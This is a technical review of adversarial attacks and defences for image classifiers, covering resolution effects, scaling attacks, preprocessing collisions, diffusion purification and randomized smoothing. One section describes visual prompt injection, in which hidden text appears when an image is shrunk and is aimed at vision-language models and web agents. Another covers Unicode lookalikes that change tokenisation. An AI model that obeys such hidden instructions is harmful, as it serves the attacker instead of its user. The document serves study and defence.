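Some systems divide each image by its own standard deviation instead of a fixed one, which does affect vulnerability. In a low-contrast image with a standard deviation of 0.05, a perturbation of 8/255 becomes about 0.63, five times as large as in the CIFAR-10 example. Fixed normalisation can also affect vulnerability if it is applied before training, because it may change which boundary the network learns. Whitening had an extreme effect of this kind on Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers.

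### Gradients and the number of pixels

Copying pixels to enlarge an image need not shrink a linear classifier's margin, but neural networks start from random weights whose size depends on the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues began with a single neuron connected to $d$ input values. The usual initialisation gives each weight a variance of about $1/d$, which keeps the neuron's output at a similar size however many inputs it has. A typical weight is then about $1/\sqrt{d}$. If an attacker changes every input by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction, the output changes by about

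$$\varepsilon \times d \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that the attacker's effect would grow in proportion to the number of inputs, $d$, because they treated the average weight as fixed. Once that assumption is corrected, the effect grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, so going from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 multiplies the number of inputs by 49 and the attacker's effect by 7.

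Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same square-root growth holds at initialisation for ReLU networks made of fully connected and convolutional layers, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof does not cover residual networks. Average pooling makes the gradients smaller.

Training changes the weights, so the proof doesn't establish how trained networks behave. The team enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, then trained networks of nearly identical design on each size. The gradients still grew with $\sqrt{d}$, and networks with larger inputs were more vulnerable, although clean accuracy was the same at every size. Stronger adversarial training weakened this trend and eventually removed it, at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall. Perturbations in these tests were limited to 0.08% of the pixel range, a fifth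 of one brightness level, so the results are weak evidence about larger perturbations.

Gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, and this gap also grew with $\sqrt{d}$. The team suggested that networks' gradients may return to roughly their initial values away from the training data.

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi and colleagues argued that the greater vulnerability of networks trained on larger images is a weakness of training, not a necessary result of higher resolution. They enlarged MNIST digits by copying pixels and found that standard training produced much more vulnerable networks on the larger digits. But they proved that enlarging images this way does not change the best possible robustness per pixel. If every classifier of 28-by-28-pixel digits has adversarial examples within an $L_2$ distance of $\varepsilon$ for some share of images,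 every classifier of the 56-by-56 copies has them within $2\varepsilon$ for the same share, and vice versa. The doubled distance is the same change per pixel because the larger image has four times as many pixels. In line with this result, each doubling of the image's width roughly doubled the perturbations that adversarially trained networks could withstand.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared the 56-by-56 digits, which have 3,136 input values, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable under both kinds of training. Since the two tasks have almost the same dimension and the same number of classes, the team attributed the difference to the greater complexity of the CIFAR-10 images.

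### Photographs at higher resolution

Enlarging an image by copying pixels adds no information, whereas a real photograph contains more detail at higher resolution. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment with about 80,000 ImageNet photographs, shrunk from 256 pixels per side. Vulnerability again rose with resolution. But adversarial training gave a much better combination of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, so shrinking images was a poor substitute for adversarial training.

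*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) reports a similar trend for networks that distinguished dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. As resolution increased, vulnerability rose while the images' estimated intrinsic dimension stayed the same. This fits Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's codimension explanation, because higher resolution adds directions in which natural images do not vary. Padding small images of clothing with grey pixels, which adds dimensions but no information, also increased vulnerability.

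In the widest comparison, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on images of seeds and food and on the output of ten image generators, at four resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels per side. They measured how much distortion it took to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table converts their results for a ResNet-50 on the food photographs to a "typical change", the root mean square change per pixel value on the 0–255 scale.

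| Pixels per side | Standard training, typical change | Adversarial training, typical change | Adversarial training, $L_2$ length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.94 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 128 | 0.56 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 256 | 0.37 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| 400 | 0.33 | 1.9 | 5.2 |

Between the smallest and largest images, the typical change to each value needed to fool the adversarially trained network fell by a factor of 2.4, but the $L_2$ length of the whole change rose by a factor of 2.6, because the largest images have 39 times as many values. Higher resolution therefore helps an attacker who must keep each pixel's change faint, but not one with a fixed $L_2$ budget. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured mean squared error, which rises and falls with the typical change. The error needed to fool the most robust network at each resolution fell about 6-fold on the food images and more than 20-fold on the task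 of identifying which generator had made an image.

The team did not determine the cause. One of their four designs uses CLIP's image encoder, which resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so its network receives the same number of values whatever the original resolution. On the food photographs, the mean squared error needed to fool this design still fell 6.5-fold as the original resolution increased. The network's input dimension cannot explain that drop, so the extra detail in larger originals, or the resizing step, probably contributes.

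The general impossibility proofs don't explain the trend either, since they assume that each class is spread over a sizeable part of the input space. To test this assumption, the team enclosed each class in a box aligned with the directions in which its images vary. For the seed images, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths shrank from about 0.45 for 32×32 images to 0.05 for 96×96 images. Shafahi and colleagues' formula gives no guarantee for classes this compact. The box sizes are rough estimates, because the team had to create at least 30,000 altered copies per class from a much smaller set of originals.

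Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class needed more distortion than attacks where any error counted, but the difference shrank as resolution rose. The team also proved that if the target class occupies a thousandth of the input space, the extra $L_2$ distance is at most about 1.5, however many pixels the image has. But this proof again assumes that classes are spread out, which their own box measurements cast doubt on.

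### Scaling algorithms that skip pixels

A deployed classifier often shrinks a large photograph to fit its network's input size, and some scaling algorithms ignore most of the pixels. In *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019), Xiao, Chen and colleagues exploited this to create images that look different after scaling. *Adversarial RAW* (2022) illustrates the effect with a picture of a dog that turns into a cat when software shrinks it.

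In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) traced image-scaling attacks to scaling algorithms that give some pixels more weight than others. Nearest-neighbour scaling, for example, keeps one pixel from each block and discards the rest, so reducing a 2,240-by-2,240-pixel image to 224 by 224 keeps one pixel in every 100. The network receives only that 1%, while a person looking at the original mostly sees the other 99%.

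Basic bilinear scaling calculates each new pixel from the four nearest original ones. At this ratio it still ignores 96% of the image, because the four-pixel window is much narrower than the gap between windows. Some software avoids these gaps by widening the window as the image shrinks. Area scaling averages every pixel in the block equally. The table shows what it takes to change one pixel of the small image by 100 brightness levels, assuming the bilinear window gives its four pixels equal weight.

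| Scaling method | Pixels used per block of 100 | Smallest $L_2$ change to the block | How the change is spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 100 levels | One pixel by 100 |
| Basic bilinear | 4 | 200 levels | Four pixels by 100 each |
| Area | 100 | 1,000 levels | All 100 pixels by 100 each |

With area scaling, an attacker has to change the average brightness of the whole block, which a person would notice.

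These attacks alter few pixels but may change each of them a lot, so they fall outside an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. A network's robust accuracy at that budget therefore doesn't measure its resistance to them. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) points out that the attacks would work even if the network had no adversarial examples. The attacker needs to know only the scaling algorithm and the network's input size. Xiao and colleagues reported misclassifications by cloud services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent even though these details were hidden. The attacks can also conceal harmful training images from someone who checks a dataset at full size.

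### Preventing and detecting scaling attacks

*Preventing image scaling attacks on machine learning*, an announcement from BIFOLD, a research institute involved in the 2020 study, describes two remedies from that study. One is to use a scaling algorithm that withstands the attack. The other is to reconstruct the attacked image, which is feasible because the attack leaves most pixels unchanged. Quiring and colleagues claimed that their defence prevents every variant of the attack, and tested it against adaptive and non-adaptive attackers. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) concluded that the attacks are easy to detect and defeat, and that only some of the preprocessing methods in popular machine learning platforms are vulnerable by default.

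Detection is useful when an operator cannot change the scaling algorithm or wants to know whether someone has attempted an attack. Quiring, Müller and Rieck tested detectors on all major learning platforms and scaling algorithms. The detectors reliably found attacks that replaced the whole scaled image, even when the attacker adapted to them. They also performed well when attacks changed only small parts of the image.

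This problem is easier to fix than a fragile learned boundary, because its cause is a short, known calculation. But the fix does not stop ordinary adversarial examples. If an attacker raises every pixel in a block by 8/255, area scaling passes the full 8/255 on to the network.

### Different images that become identical

Even a preprocessing algorithm that uses every pixel can erase a visible difference. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) studies when preprocessing makes two images with different correct answers identical. It focuses on vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text.

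Many image libraries store a scaling filter's weights as whole numbers, so resizing multiplies the image by an integer matrix, $K$, before the final rounding. Two images become identical after resizing if their difference $D$ satisfies $KD = 0$. Shrinking an image leaves fewer values than it started with, so non-zero solutions always exist, and some provably consist entirely of whole numbers. But pixel values run only from 0 to 255, so a solution is usable only if no entry exceeds 255 in absolute value.

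Whether a usable pattern exists depends on the filter and the resize ratio. Each number in the table is the largest brightness change in the smallest pattern the team found.

| Filter | 1.5 times smaller | 2 times | 3 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic | Ruled out | 3 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Bilinear | Ruled out | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Box | Not resolved | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lanczos | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Not resolved | 16 |

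Collisions are ruled out only for the kind of pattern the team constructs; other images could still become identical through rounding. Area scaling, the remedy for scaling attacks, is equivalent to the box filter at whole-number ratios, so it doesn't prevent these collisions. Unlike a scaling attack, which makes hidden content appear in the small image, a collision makes visible content disappear from it.

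The team built 45 pairs of images for three vision-language models. In each pair, one image had an extra visible band, which changed the correct answer to a counting question. Preprocessing made the two images identical in all 45 pairs, but in none of 147 control attempts. Some controls used patterns calculated with fractions and then rounded to whole pixel values, and about 1% of their values still differed after resizing. The models' output scores were exactly equal for the 18 pairs where the team could compare them.

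The two images in such a pair have different correct answers but reach the model as the same input, so no training method can raise its average accuracy on the pair above half. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, in which the model's response changes although the correct answer stays the same. In most of the pairs, some pixels differed by 60 brightness levels, which is not a faint change.

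Collisions are probably rare in ordinary use. Of 200 benchmark images, none had an original size that gave a whole-number resize ratio. Resizing them all to a suitable size produced working pairs for 48, but the marks were clearly legible in only eight. Compressing a file as a JPEG can also break the match. However, an attacker who supplies the file can choose its dimensions.

### Text that appears when an image shrinks

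Scaling an image can also reveal a hidden instruction to a vision-language model. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that a model processes for someone else. Cakiroglu and colleagues cite Zeeshan and Satti's 2025 demonstration of scaling attacks on deployed systems. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a related method works.

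Researchers generated 300 images with text concealed in detailed scenes. An attack counted as successful only if the model did not report the text at 512 by 512 pixels but did report it at 64 by 64. Their images had an average success rate of 58.75% across GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash, compared with 41.08% for images from the best existing generator they tested.

This rate depended on extreme shrinking, and fell to 17.68% at 128 pixels per side, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336. Zhao and colleagues describe the 64-pixel setting as a stress test, not an assumption about how deployed models resize images. Every configuration that Cakiroglu and colleagues screened gave the network at least 224 pixels per side, so the rates at 224 and 336 are more relevant to models like those.

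A model can also report hidden text without obeying it. When the team placed the images in web pages for AI agents to use, the agents noticed more hidden instructions but followed them only about 4% of the time.

Area scaling would probably not prevent this attack, because the text is part of the image's coarse structure, which averaging preserves. Five generic input transformations gave little protection in the team's tests. Their own detector, ScaleGuard, which checks an image for consistency across several scales, reduced the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% when the attacker had one round to adapt. One round is a limited test, since a real attacker could keep adapting. ScaleGuard rejected none of the matched harmless images.

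### Why knowing the preprocessing saves queries

A black-box attack needs more queries if many of them reveal nothing. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini argued in 2022 that attackers can use fewer queries by taking the preprocessing into account.

In the nearest-neighbour example, a colour image of 2,240 by 2,240 pixels has about 15 million values, so estimating a complete gradient by nudging each one up and down takes about 30 million queries. The scaling algorithm discards 99% of the pixels, so an attacker who knows which ones it keeps needs only about 300,000 queries. The attacker can also make the perturbation smaller by confining it to those pixels. A perturbation spread evenly over the whole image has to be ten times as long to change the network's input by the same amount, because only 1% of its squared length reaches the network.

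Rounding also wastes the attacker's queries. If $g$ rounds each value to the nearest of a few levels, a small nudge usually leaves the network's input unchanged, and the attacker may wrongly conclude that the boundary is far away. An attacker who knows the spacing between levels can work out how large a nudge to try.

Keeping the preprocessing secret offers limited protection. Besides the 2019 attacks on cloud services, Cakiroglu and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues (2026) showing that an attacker can recover a vision-language model's preprocessing configuration using only queries.

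### Text encoding and tokenisation

Text also goes through preprocessing before it reaches a model. Computers store it as code points, numbers defined by the Unicode standard, and a tokeniser then divides it into words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. In a 2023 talk on detecting scaling attacks, Quiring listed text-processing steps that create a new attack surface, including tokenisation, lowercase conversion, stemming (reducing words to a common root) and the removal of common words.

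A tokeniser receives text as code points, which can differ even when the characters look the same. The Latin letter "a" has the code point 97, while the Cyrillic letter that looks the same has 1072. Swapping one for the other leaves a word looking unchanged but can give the model a completely different sequence of tokens. Unicode also includes characters with no visible width, and it can store an accented letter either as one code point or as a letter followed by a separate accent. Cakiroglu and colleagues cite Boucher and colleagues' 2022 work on visually identical strings that produce different token sequences.

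The opposite mismatch occurs when preprocessing merges texts that a reader would distinguish. Lowercasing turns "US" into "us". If a system removes "not" as a common word, "not good" and "good" become identical, and no classifier can tell them apart.

Unicode normalisation converts some alternative encodings, such as the two ways to encode an accented letter, to a standard form, but it leaves lookalikes such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a" distinct. Its more aggressive variants also turn superscripts into ordinary digits, so "2⁵", which equals 32, becomes "25".

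## Whether transforming the input can remove adversarial perturbations

A transformation defence leaves the trained network unchanged and applies a preprocessing step $g$ to its input. The designer chooses $g$ to discard detail that the label does not depend on, hoping to remove the adversarial perturbation too. For example, slightly blurring a photograph of a cat or reducing its number of colours leaves the cat recognisable but may remove the perturbation, which is faint and often looks like noise. The defence has to work against every perturbation within the budget, including those an attacker designs with knowledge of $g$.

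### Rounding, compression, smoothing and thermometer encoding

Bit-depth reduction stores each pixel value with fewer levels. Suppose $g$ rounds every value on the 0–255 scale to the nearest multiple of 32, and the attacker may change each value by up to 8:

- A value of 100 rounds to 96. Raised to 108, it still rounds to 96, so the change vanishes.
- A value of 110 also rounds to 96. Raised to 118, it rounds to 128, so a change of 8 becomes a change of 32.

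When pixel values are rounded to multiples of 32, an attacker who can raise each value by 8 can still push some of them over a rounding threshold. If the values are spread evenly, a quarter of them are close enough to cross. Each of those rises by 32 after rounding, so the average rise is 8, the same as without rounding. A linear classifier adds up many small changes, so on average rounding doesn't protect it. Rounding helps more when most values are far from any threshold, as in the black-and-white digits of MNIST.

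JPEG compression splits the image into 8×8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern rather than the pixel values. It usually rounds the fine patterns more roughly, so faint fine detail often rounds to zero. The attacker can respond by using coarser patterns or by changing a pattern's strength enough that it rounds to a different value.

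A simple smoothing filter replaces each pixel value with the average of its three-by-three neighbourhood. Like area scaling, this shrinks random changes (from 8 to about 2.7) but does not shrink a change that all nine values share.

Thermometer encoding replaces each value, scaled from 0 to 1, with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, digit $k$ is 1 if the value exceeds $k/10$, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break up the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. As with rounding, most small changes to the value don't change the code, but going from 0.69 to 0.71 changes the seventh digit from 0 to 1.

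### How a transformation hides the direction of attack

A rounding step is flat between thresholds, so projected gradient descent (PGD) gets a zero gradient and stalls. This gradient masking makes robust accuracy look high even if the decision boundary is as close to the inputs as before.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, changed how researchers judged such defences. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose developers claimed but did not prove robustness to white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the team broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits each original paper set for the attacker. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the team could not reduce their claimed robustness.

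Their main technique replaces the transformation's derivative with an approximation. A transformation defence usually keeps $g(x)$ close to $x$, because otherwise the network would no longer recognise the picture. Such a function has to rise about as fast as $x$ over longer distances, even if it rises in jumps, as the average in the rounding example shows. The attacker can therefore apply the real transformation when computing the network's output, and treat its derivative as 1 when computing the gradient:

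$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

In Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the attacker replaces the input transformation with the identity function when calculating gradients, or with another smooth function if the transformation is not close to the identity. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors average out well enough to reach the decision boundary.

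Attacking a defence that uses random transformations requires a second technique. If the defence resizes each image by a random amount, the gradient for one size may be useless for the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws, so that the perturbation works for most of them. The table shows some of the results. The $L_\infty$ budget was 0.031 (about 8/255), except for the image transformations, which the team tested in $L_2$.

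| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy its developers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Best of five image transformations, including JPEG and bit-depth reduction | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

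Thermometer encoding made adversarial training less effective. Networks given the same kind of training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy under attack, which was higher than with it. The encoding weakened the attack used in training, so the encoded network never learned to resist a strong one.

PixelDefend uses a generative model, which learns what natural images look like, to replace each input with a more probable image nearby. Defense-GAN similarly replaces each input with an image that its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the digit images that the generator can produce, so even a perfect replacement step would leave them unchanged. The actual replacement step was imprecise, and the attack on the complete system succeeded only 45% of the time.

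### What a sound evaluation includes

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack works better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

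The second sign had already appeared in the developers' own tests of thermometer encoding. Adversarial images made using another network lowered accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%.

Passing all five checks does not prove that a defence is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the checks as sufficient, particularly for networks with injected noise, although they miss some cases of masking. It is more important to test the defence with an adaptive attack, designed only once the defence is final. As in AutoAttack, an image should count as robust only if every attack on it fails. The attacker should also get as many steps as the search needs, because a defence is no more robust if it only increases the time needed to find an adversarial example from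 one second to ten.

### Adding noise and removing it again

Diffusion purification is a more ambitious transformation. A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps, using a neural network trained to denoise images. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used such a model to clean inputs before classification. Their method, DiffPure, works as follows:

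1. Shrink the input slightly and add Gaussian noise:
$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon,$$
where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise increases.
2. Run the diffusion model's denoising steps from that noise level back to a clean image.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The method needs no adversarial examples for training and works with an existing classifier. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images grow more alike as noise increases. But too much noise destroys the content that determines the label, so they looked for an intermediate amount.

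With a common noise schedule, a tenth of the full diffusion process gives $\alpha \approx 0.90$. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels per value, about five times the attacker's change of 8 levels. But the noise is spread over all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, while the perturbation points in a single direction. If the attacker changes every value by 8, the noise along that direction is only about a tenth as large as the perturbation. The noise alone therefore does not mask a worst-case perturbation, and the defense depends heavily on the denoising network.

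Under AutoAttack, DiffPure's robust accuracy was up to 5.44 percentage points higher on CIFAR-10 and up to 7.68 points higher on ImageNet than that of the best adversarially trained networks then available. Against types of attack that those networks had not been trained on, it led by up to 36 points.

### Lower figures under better attacks

Attacking DiffPure requires the gradient through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate results takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues avoided storing them by using the adjoint method, which reconstructs the denoising path backwards with a numerical solver. The solver's errors can make the gradient inaccurate.

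Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed gradients through a shortened process with fewer denoising steps, which fits in memory. They ran 200 steps of PGD and averaged each gradient over 20 random draws. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 74.38% with adjoint gradients to 46.84%, while an adversarially trained classifier of the same size had 66.01% under PGD. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 38.71%, close to the 39.11% of the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the comparison, though the attack there ran for only 20 steps. DiffPure also had higher clean accuracy than that ResNet-50.

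Lee and Kim also put a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier, which lowered its robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%. The denoising network may have given the attacker a second target.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, argue that an attacker with accurate gradients can exploit the denoising network's own errors to make it produce an image that the classifier mislabels. They found faults in earlier gradient code, including denoising steps that did not match between the forward and backward calculations. They also objected to the usual test, which purified the final attacked image only once.

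Suppose random purification leaves an attacked image misclassified 20% of the time. The image will probably pass a single trial and count as robust, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$ chance of succeeding at least once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had raised the same concern about resubmission in *DiffHammer*. Kassis and colleagues proposed classifying several purified copies and taking the majority label, which would be wrong less than 1% of the time in this example.

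The table shows DiffPure's results on CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The two teams did not always use the same classifier or test images.

| Team | Attack and test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | BPDA | 81.45% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, adjoint gradients | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, gradients through a shortened process | 46.84% |
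| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients, one purification | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients, majority of ten | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients, any error among ten | 17.19% |

BPDA had broken the simpler transformations but was the weakest attack here. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to how much each purifier changes a clean image. Mean filters, Gaussian filters and JPEG compression change it little, so treating their derivative as 1 works fairly well. Diffusion purifiers change it more, so the approximation no longer fits. The paper also finds that purification rarely restores the original input and more often suppresses or redirects the perturbation.

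Some of the remaining robustness comes from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who knows the random noise in advance, and concluded that the purifiers mostly avoid effective attack directions instead of removing the perturbation. A majority vote over several purified copies uses that randomness well, but it does not protect against every faint change. Kassis and colleagues also built an attack from smooth changes to neighbouring pixels, limited by a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 copies.

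### Newer purifiers and their computing cost

Researchers have continued to propose diffusion purifiers but have tested them with varying rigor. MimicDiffusion generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Its developers reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but their attack computed no meaningful gradient through the guidance. Kassis and colleagues restored that gradient and measured robust accuracy of 25.78% by majority vote, and 2.73% when a single error among 128 purifications counted as a failure.

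*MANI-Pure* (2025) tested a new purifier with ten PGD steps and ten random draws per gradient, far fewer than Lee and Kim had used. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences, but uses it with full gradients to allow comparison with adversarial training. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard diffusion purifiers fell to 0.0% under the smooth attack from *DiffBreak*, while its own purifier remained substantially more robust. The developers ran that test themselves, and Kassis and colleagues' experience with MimicDiffusion is a reason to wait for an independent test.

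The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model Bunzel lists keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget and needs one pass through a network per image. Lee and Kim's improved purifier, which reached 55.82% under PGD with a smaller classifier, takes 470 denoising steps per run and combines ten runs by vote, for a total of 4,700 passes through the denoising network per image.

Faster versions of these defences exist. *NADD* (2026) uses diffusion models with 38 steps, few enough that an attacker can also feasibly compute full gradients. *ADBM* (2024) found that cutting the denoising steps from 100 to one with a faster sampling method left robust accuracy at about 41%. But *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks* (May 2026) still describes memory use and randomness as obstacles to evaluating these defences reliably. Defences that need a lot of computation can therefore seem more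 robust than they are, because researchers often test them with fewer attack steps.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing also adds noise, but it uses the noise to prove a margin. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier $f$ and define a new classifier that returns the class $f$ would choose most often for noisy copies of the input:

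$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\bigl(f(x+\epsilon) = c\bigr), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $g$ is the complete smoothed classifier, not a preprocessing step. If the most common class has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other class has at most $p_B$, no perturbation with an $L_2$ length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the smoothed classifier's answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$,

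$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.$$

The proof for two classes considers the worst base classifier that fits the known probability. An attack shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The classifier that loses the most votes from this shift has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and after the shift the original class still has a probability of

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

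In the example, a shift of 0.3 lowers the probability from 90% to about 75%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the vote could change. Ford and colleagues used the same calculation to estimate the distance to a flat boundary. Here the calculation gives a guarantee for any base classifier $f$, however curved its boundary, because the guarantee applies to the vote, not to $f$ itself.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified from the two probabilities alone. Their certificate requires no particular architecture, unlike those based on a Lipschitz constant. It also doesn't depend on any attack having failed, so masked gradients cannot inflate the radius.

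### What the guarantee covers and costs

The proof shows that the answer stays the same within the radius, not that it is correct. It also applies only to $L_2$ distances. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 3/255 each gives a perturbation with an $L_2$ length of 0.64, so a radius of 0.64 does not cover the usual $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of less than 0.5/255 per value reaches the same length.

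Accuracy is one cost of larger radii. More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes the pictures harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

| $L_2$ radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy guaranteed within the radius | Noise level $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
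| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

The other drawback is computing time. The defender cannot calculate a neural network's class probabilities exactly, so they estimate them by classifying many noisy copies of the image, and the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. Suppose the noise level is 0.5 and all 100 copies of an image receive the same label. With 99.9% confidence, $p_A$ is at least 0.933, and the certified radius is 0.75. If 100,000 copies all receive the same label, the radius rises to 1.9. A large certified radius therefore takes many passes through the network, even for an image that the classifier never gets wrong.

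The theorem holds for any base classifier, so $f$ can include a diffusion model that denoises each copy before classification. Kassis and colleagues point out that existing certified purifiers of this kind need thousands of samples per image. The guarantee also covers only perturbations within the certified radius, and a smooth change across a whole image can exceed that radius while remaining hard for a person to notice.
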